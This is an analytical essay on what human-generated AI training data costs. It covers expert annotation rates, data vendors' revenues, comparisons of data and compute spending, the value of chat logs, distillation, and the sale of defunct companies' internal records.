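AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that vendors advertise. The table gives the highest and lowest vendor medians on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
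| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Vendors hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. But even among jobs open to people in the United States, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 for law, medicine and finance, compared with $24 at Volga Partners. Vendors evidently use the same job titles for very different work.

Headline rates are higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* puts Mercor's average in October 2026 at $110 an hour.

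These are advertised rates, and few people seem to earn them full time. Mercor said in May that it was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors, or about $470 each. At $110 an hour, that is a little over four hours of work a week. General work also pays far less than the averages. Contractors on a Mercor project involving Meta's short videos told Forbes that they had earned $21 an hour until the project ended suddenly in November 2025, and that Mercor then invited them to another at $16. Mercor called the report inaccurate.

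A developer pays more than the contractor receives, because the vendor keeps a share. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so $1 of pay costs the customer about $1.50. The table applies that ratio to pay rates reported for different projects, but the working times are guesses.

| Example | Assumed time and pay | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two short answers | 3 minutes at $16 an hour | $1.20 |
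| Rating several answers and explaining the ratings | 15 minutes at $50 an hour | $19 |
| A legal task with a rubric, including review | 3 hours at $75 an hour | $340 |
| A simulated software fault | 10 hours at $110 an hour | $1,650 |

The most expensive examples can cost the least per use, because a model can attempt a task with an automatic check many times and learn from each attempt. A demonstration shows the model only one good answer. After 1,000 attempts, the simulated fault has cost $1.65 per attempt. Rubrics offer the same saving if a model can apply them. Mercor told Time that AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time in its own APEX tests.

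### What the vendors earn

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote on X in July that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor took in about $167 million in June and an average of $89 million in each of the previous five months.

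Mercor's payments to contractors support this jump, which is sharp enough to invite doubt. If contractors receive two-thirds of revenue, the $14 million a week in May corresponds to revenue of about $91 million a month. By August, Mercor was paying them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. On the same assumption, that corresponds to about $180 million a month, so June was apparently not a single exceptional month. Both payment figures come from Mercor, however.

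All of these revenue figures are gross, so they include the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises more of The Information's report.

Figures for Mercor's rivals are less complete:

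| Vendor | Reported revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion annualised, up from $550 million in January | two people familiar with its finances, quoted by The Information |
| Surge AI | more than $1 billion in 2024 | Reuters, citing unnamed sources |
| Scale AI | about $870 million in 2024, with $2 billion expected for 2025 | Bloomberg |

Scale AI made its forecast before Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Some of Scale's other customers then reportedly stopped working with it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A laboratory's orders reveal what its models are bad at, so it has good reason to avoid a vendor that a competitor partly owns.

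Mercor depends heavily on a few customers. Makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Dina, Mercor has lost Meta's business because of the March breach. Mercor forecasts that foundation model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, when it expects to take in nearly $69 billion, about 34 times its June rate. It plans to do this by selling tests and training to ordinary businesses.

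Investors backed this plan. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Part of the money bought shares from employees. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how much was new capital. Nvidia, one of the investors, is also a growing customer, so its investment is not an independent judgment of the business.

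### Does data cost more than computing power?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They calculated the cost of labelling by adding up the revenue of vendors including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the cost of compute by adding up the reported costs of the final training runs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

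The two totals differ in scope. Vendors' revenue includes work for every customer and every model, even unreleased ones, while the compute total covers a short list of finished models. For example, Google was a long-standing customer of Scale AI, but Zhu and Kang do not name Gemini among their models. However, the labelling total omits annotators whom developers employ directly.

Gross revenue is the right measure of a developer's cost because the developer pays the whole price, including the contractor's share. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports Mercor's claim that Surge AI and Scale AI count revenue the same way, so the companies' figures can at least be added together.

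A larger problem is that Zhu and Kang, as they state, count only the compute for final training runs. This leaves out the many smaller or experimental models that researchers train first, and the large runs that fail. If this other work used more than 2.1 times as much compute as the final runs, total compute cost more than labelling. That is plausible, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and not on the final runs of released models. The result still holds for the narrower comparison between labelling and final runs, if the totals are roughly right.

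They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. This figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny company counts as much as a large one, and should not be read as growth in total spending. They attribute the growth mainly to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, but that increase could not account for most of the growth in a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million.

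Two individual models provide further evidence. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of compute. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used about 600 examples and $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume a person would charge $100 per example. The table shows how the result changes with that price.

| Assumed price per example | MiniMax-M1: data cost | Compared with compute | SkyRL-SQL: data cost | Compared with compute |
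|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 million | 28 times | $60,000 | 167 times |
| $10 | $1.4 million | 2.8 times | $6,000 | 17 times |
| $1 | $140,000 | 0.28 times | $600 | 1.7 times |

Data and compute would cost the same if each example cost $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Zhu and Kang correctly note that their conclusion would hold even if their $100 price per example were ten times too high. But neither ratio of data cost to compute cost is based on what a developer spent. The $100 is what it might cost to have a person make each example, and developers can often take problems with known answers from existing collections or have another model write them. The compute figures are also too low because they cover only the last stage of training, not the cost of building the model it started from.

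Even so, human data has become a major expense. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time investigation that put each leading laboratory's spending on it at about $1 billion a year. Lu's company sells recruiting software, but the data vendors' revenues also suggest spending on a similar scale.

### Pricing the text nobody paid for

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, reach a much larger ratio because they ask a different question. They price all the text a model learns from in pretraining, most of which developers took from the internet for nothing. They imagine paying people to write it again at 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would then cost

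$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{words}}{30 \times 60\ \text{words per hour}} \times 3.85\ \text{dollars per hour} \approx 2.1\ \text{billion dollars}$$

By this method, the data was worth at least ten times the cost of training for each of the 64 models studied, including about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. The wage and speed are deliberately low. At these rates, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition.

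Kandpal and Raffel argue about what developers owe to writers, and their figures are of little use for predicting what a developer would choose to buy. No company would commission trillions of words at random, including spam and many versions of the same news story. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, estimate money that was actually paid.

The cost of writing a chat message is a poor guide to its value. Jin and colleagues found that follow-ups containing feedback averaged 272 characters, or roughly 50 words. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, paying someone to type one would cost 11 cents, but that person would not have the user's actual problem or know that the first answer was wrong.

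### What a log costs

A company with a popular chatbot gets its log almost free, because it has already paid to run the service. It spends money on finding the useful parts. Out of one million follow-up messages, 170,000 would be negative at the 17% rate Peng and colleagues found in WildChat. If 47.9% of those would improve the answer for other users, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model judged, the company would have about 81,400 useful messages.

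Sorting the messages automatically is cheap. If a model reads 2,000 tokens for each of one million follow-ups, at $1 per million tokens, the first pass costs $2,000. If a specialist then spends six minutes checking each of the roughly 81,000 remaining corrections, at $95 an hour, the total is about $770,000, or $9.50 per example. Buying the same number of new examples at $100 each would cost $8.1 million.

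Only the 17% and the 47.9% come from measurements, and both describe public chat logs with mostly older models. The six minutes, the $95, the $100 and the price of tokens are assumptions, and so is the idea that every correction passes the specialist's check. A fuller formula is

$$\text{cost per usable example} = \frac{\text{hourly rate} \times \text{hours of review}}{\text{share that passes}} + \frac{\text{fixed costs}}{\text{number of usable examples}}$$

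The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves fixed costs out.

| Change | Cost per usable example |
|---|---|
| None | $9.50 |
| The specialist receives $95, and the vendor's share comes on top | $14.25 |
| Only 30% of the corrections pass | $32 |
| Each review takes 30 minutes | $47.50 |
| Specialists read all one million messages, six minutes each | $117 |

The two measured percentages determine how many examples the company gets from the log, but they don't affect the $9.50, because specialists see only the messages that remain after sorting. The hourly rate also matters less than it appears to, since the same specialists would presumably write the new examples. At $95 an hour, $100 buys 63 minutes of work. The tenfold saving therefore depends entirely on the assumption that checking a correction takes about a tenth as long as making a new example.

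For some material, correcting a logged conversation may be faster than writing a new example. A programmer can confirm in six minutes that a software library no longer has a certain function. But a physician who has to read a long conversation, guess at the patient's history and write a better answer may take as long as they would to start from scratch. If the alternative is a simple comparison that costs $1.20, the log is the more expensive source.

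The last row of the table shows that without automatic sorting, examples from the log would cost more than new ones, because specialists would have to find the useful corrections themselves. A classifier with many false alarms also raises the cost, though by less, because specialists spend most of their time rejecting what it flagged.

Fixed costs favour large companies. Removing personal information, handling deletions, paying lawyers and building the software might cost $2 million, another invented figure. That adds about $25 per example when spread over 81,400 examples, but only 25 cents per example if the log has 100 million follow-ups. Checking every correction in the larger log would cost $77 million, so the company would probably have specialists check a sample and rely on the classifier for the rest. Logs become very cheap only when people stop checking them, and then errors such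 as penalising proper refusals end up in the training data.

The two kinds of example also differ in what a model can learn from them. A developer whose model is weak on contract law can order 5,000 tasks on it. If contract law makes up 1% of the usable corrections, the million messages contain only about 800 on the subject, some from people who misunderstood their contracts. The purchased tasks, however, reflect what lawyers imagine clients will ask.

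### Who can use each source

In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or a million about every 35 seconds. A new company whose users send 10,000 follow-ups a day would need more than three months to collect the million in the example. It would have only a small log when its model was worst and most needed corrections.

Anyone with the money can buy training data. Mercor's customers include newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which have far fewer users than OpenAI or Google. Nvidia, which has no leading chatbot, combines several sources. 智通财经's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for data labelled by experts in law, finance and science. Nvidia also collects developers' interactions with its Nemotron models through OpenRouter, a service that gives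 access to many companies' models, and relies heavily on text written by other models.

Price and scarcity limit who can buy expert annotation. At $340 a task, 100,000 legal tasks cost $34 million, which a university cannot pay. Experts in a narrow field are also scarce, and a laboratory that books most of them for a year leaves few for its rivals. 周 argues that exclusive access to data from vendors like Mercor now nearly decides the competition between models, but 周 is a journalist whose publication had invited Mercor to speak at its conference.

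### Does a large log give a lasting advantage?

The usual argument for a lasting advantage is that a better model attracts more users, whose conversations improve the model, which attracts still more users. Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Peng and colleagues trained better reward models when the same amount of data came from more people. Cursor retrains its models every few hours on reactions to their latest versions, which requires a heavily used product. Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats unless users opt out also suggests that it expected to benefit from having more chats.

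Each additional logged conversation tends to add less than the one before. Once a developer knows that most people want shorter emails, for example, more messages about emails will hardly help. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a log 100 times larger reduces it only tenfold. A larger log also does nothing to correct a bias that users share, such as a liking for flattery.

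A service's size matters more for rare problems. A fault that appears once in ten million messages occurs 250 times a day on a service with 2.5 billion daily messages, but once every ten days on a service with one million. The larger company can find and fix the fault within hours, provided someone notices it among billions of messages. This advantage grows as models improve, because the remaining faults become rarer.

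A company can also compete at the top without the largest log. Zhu and Kang count Claude Sonnet 3.5 among the top models of 2024, when Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Anthropic may have made up for the missing chats with paid data, other models' output or better research. Its success suggests that money and skill can replace much of what logs provide, but it does not prove that logs have little value.

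No published experiment measures how a developer's position changes when it gains or loses a large user interaction log. Comparing companies cannot isolate the log's effect, because those with the most users also tend to have the most money, chips and researchers.

### Losing the advantage to a copy

A rival can also get some of the benefit by distillation, as the Vicuna Team did with ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on 100,000 expert examples and trains a model on them. If a competitor asks that model 100,000 questions and the answers average 1,000 tokens, the competitor pays $1,500 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. A commenter on Zhu and Kang's post asked whether data loses its value in the long run once others distil it.

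How much value a developer loses when a competitor copies its model depends on what the data taught. Style and format are easy to copy, since *LIMA* taught them to a strong pretrained model with only 1,000 examples. Skill at long tasks is harder to copy because the competitor sees the answers but not the rubric, the tests or the simulated workplace. It needs those to improve beyond the model it is copying. The competitor also needs good questions to ask the model, which interaction logs can supply. Leading developers try to prevent copying by forbidding it in their terms and blocking suspicious accounts, which at least makes it more expensive.

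Distillation reduces the value of both sources, because rivals can copy a model's answers whether experts or users shaped them. A stream of new conversations holds its value better than a fixed dataset, since the owner can keep learning after a rival has copied last month's model. A competitor also has little use for the personal history of a user it does not serve. A developer who pays for data is therefore often buying a lead of some months. That lead can still be worth $10 million to a company that earns billions from having the best model.

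### Buying other companies' messages

Developers and data vendors also buy the internal records of businesses, including emails, chats, support tickets and code. Demand rose sharply in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). These records are a by-product of other activity, like interaction logs, and are for sale to anyone, like annotation. Unlike both, they show how colleagues finish a piece of work together. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of a ticket from an employee who cannot log in, followed by engineers' discussion on Slack, an email with the solution and a code change. A developer can turn such a sequence into a task for an agent.

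The largest known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier. In August, Google bid $10 million for about 100 million employee emails, 500 million Teams messages and other internal files, beating Mercor's $7.5 million. 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) puts the price at 1.67 cents per message. The sale excluded passenger records and still needed the bankruptcy court's approval at the time. An independent firm chosen and paid by Google was to remove names and other identifying details first.

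At that price, 6,000 messages cost as much as one new $100 example. If one message in 1,000 led to a usable task, the messages for each task would cost about $17. As with chat logs, most of the cost would come afterward, when engineers and specialists would have to build the simulated workplace and write the rubric. By the earlier estimates, that work costs hundreds of dollars or more.

Prices for smaller deals vary widely. Newsroom America describes a founder who got about $25,000 for the code of a failed cryptocurrency company and expected about $15,000 more for its workplace files. SimpleClosure, which arranged the sale, had handled over 150 such deals since April. Brokers have also offered working companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Eight days after the software company Warmly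 announced that HubSpot would acquire it, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's records, and Warmly's founder refused. In their sales pitches, brokers cite $45 billion of spending by AI labs on private data, a figure they have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Buyers are still guessing what the records are worth. MIT Technology Review found that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on simulated workplaces, told the magazine that variety and depth can matter more than volume, so one business's Slack messages alone may be worth more than another's messages, emails and calendars combined. Old records show how people worked before agents took over part of the job, and they don't include people's reactions to a model's mistakes.

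The people who wrote the messages did not expect them to be sold. Spirit's flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and colleagues may recognise one another even without names. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train Grok. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) points out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to. A buyer that ignores this may have to remove the data after training on it, and none of these prices include the cost of removal.
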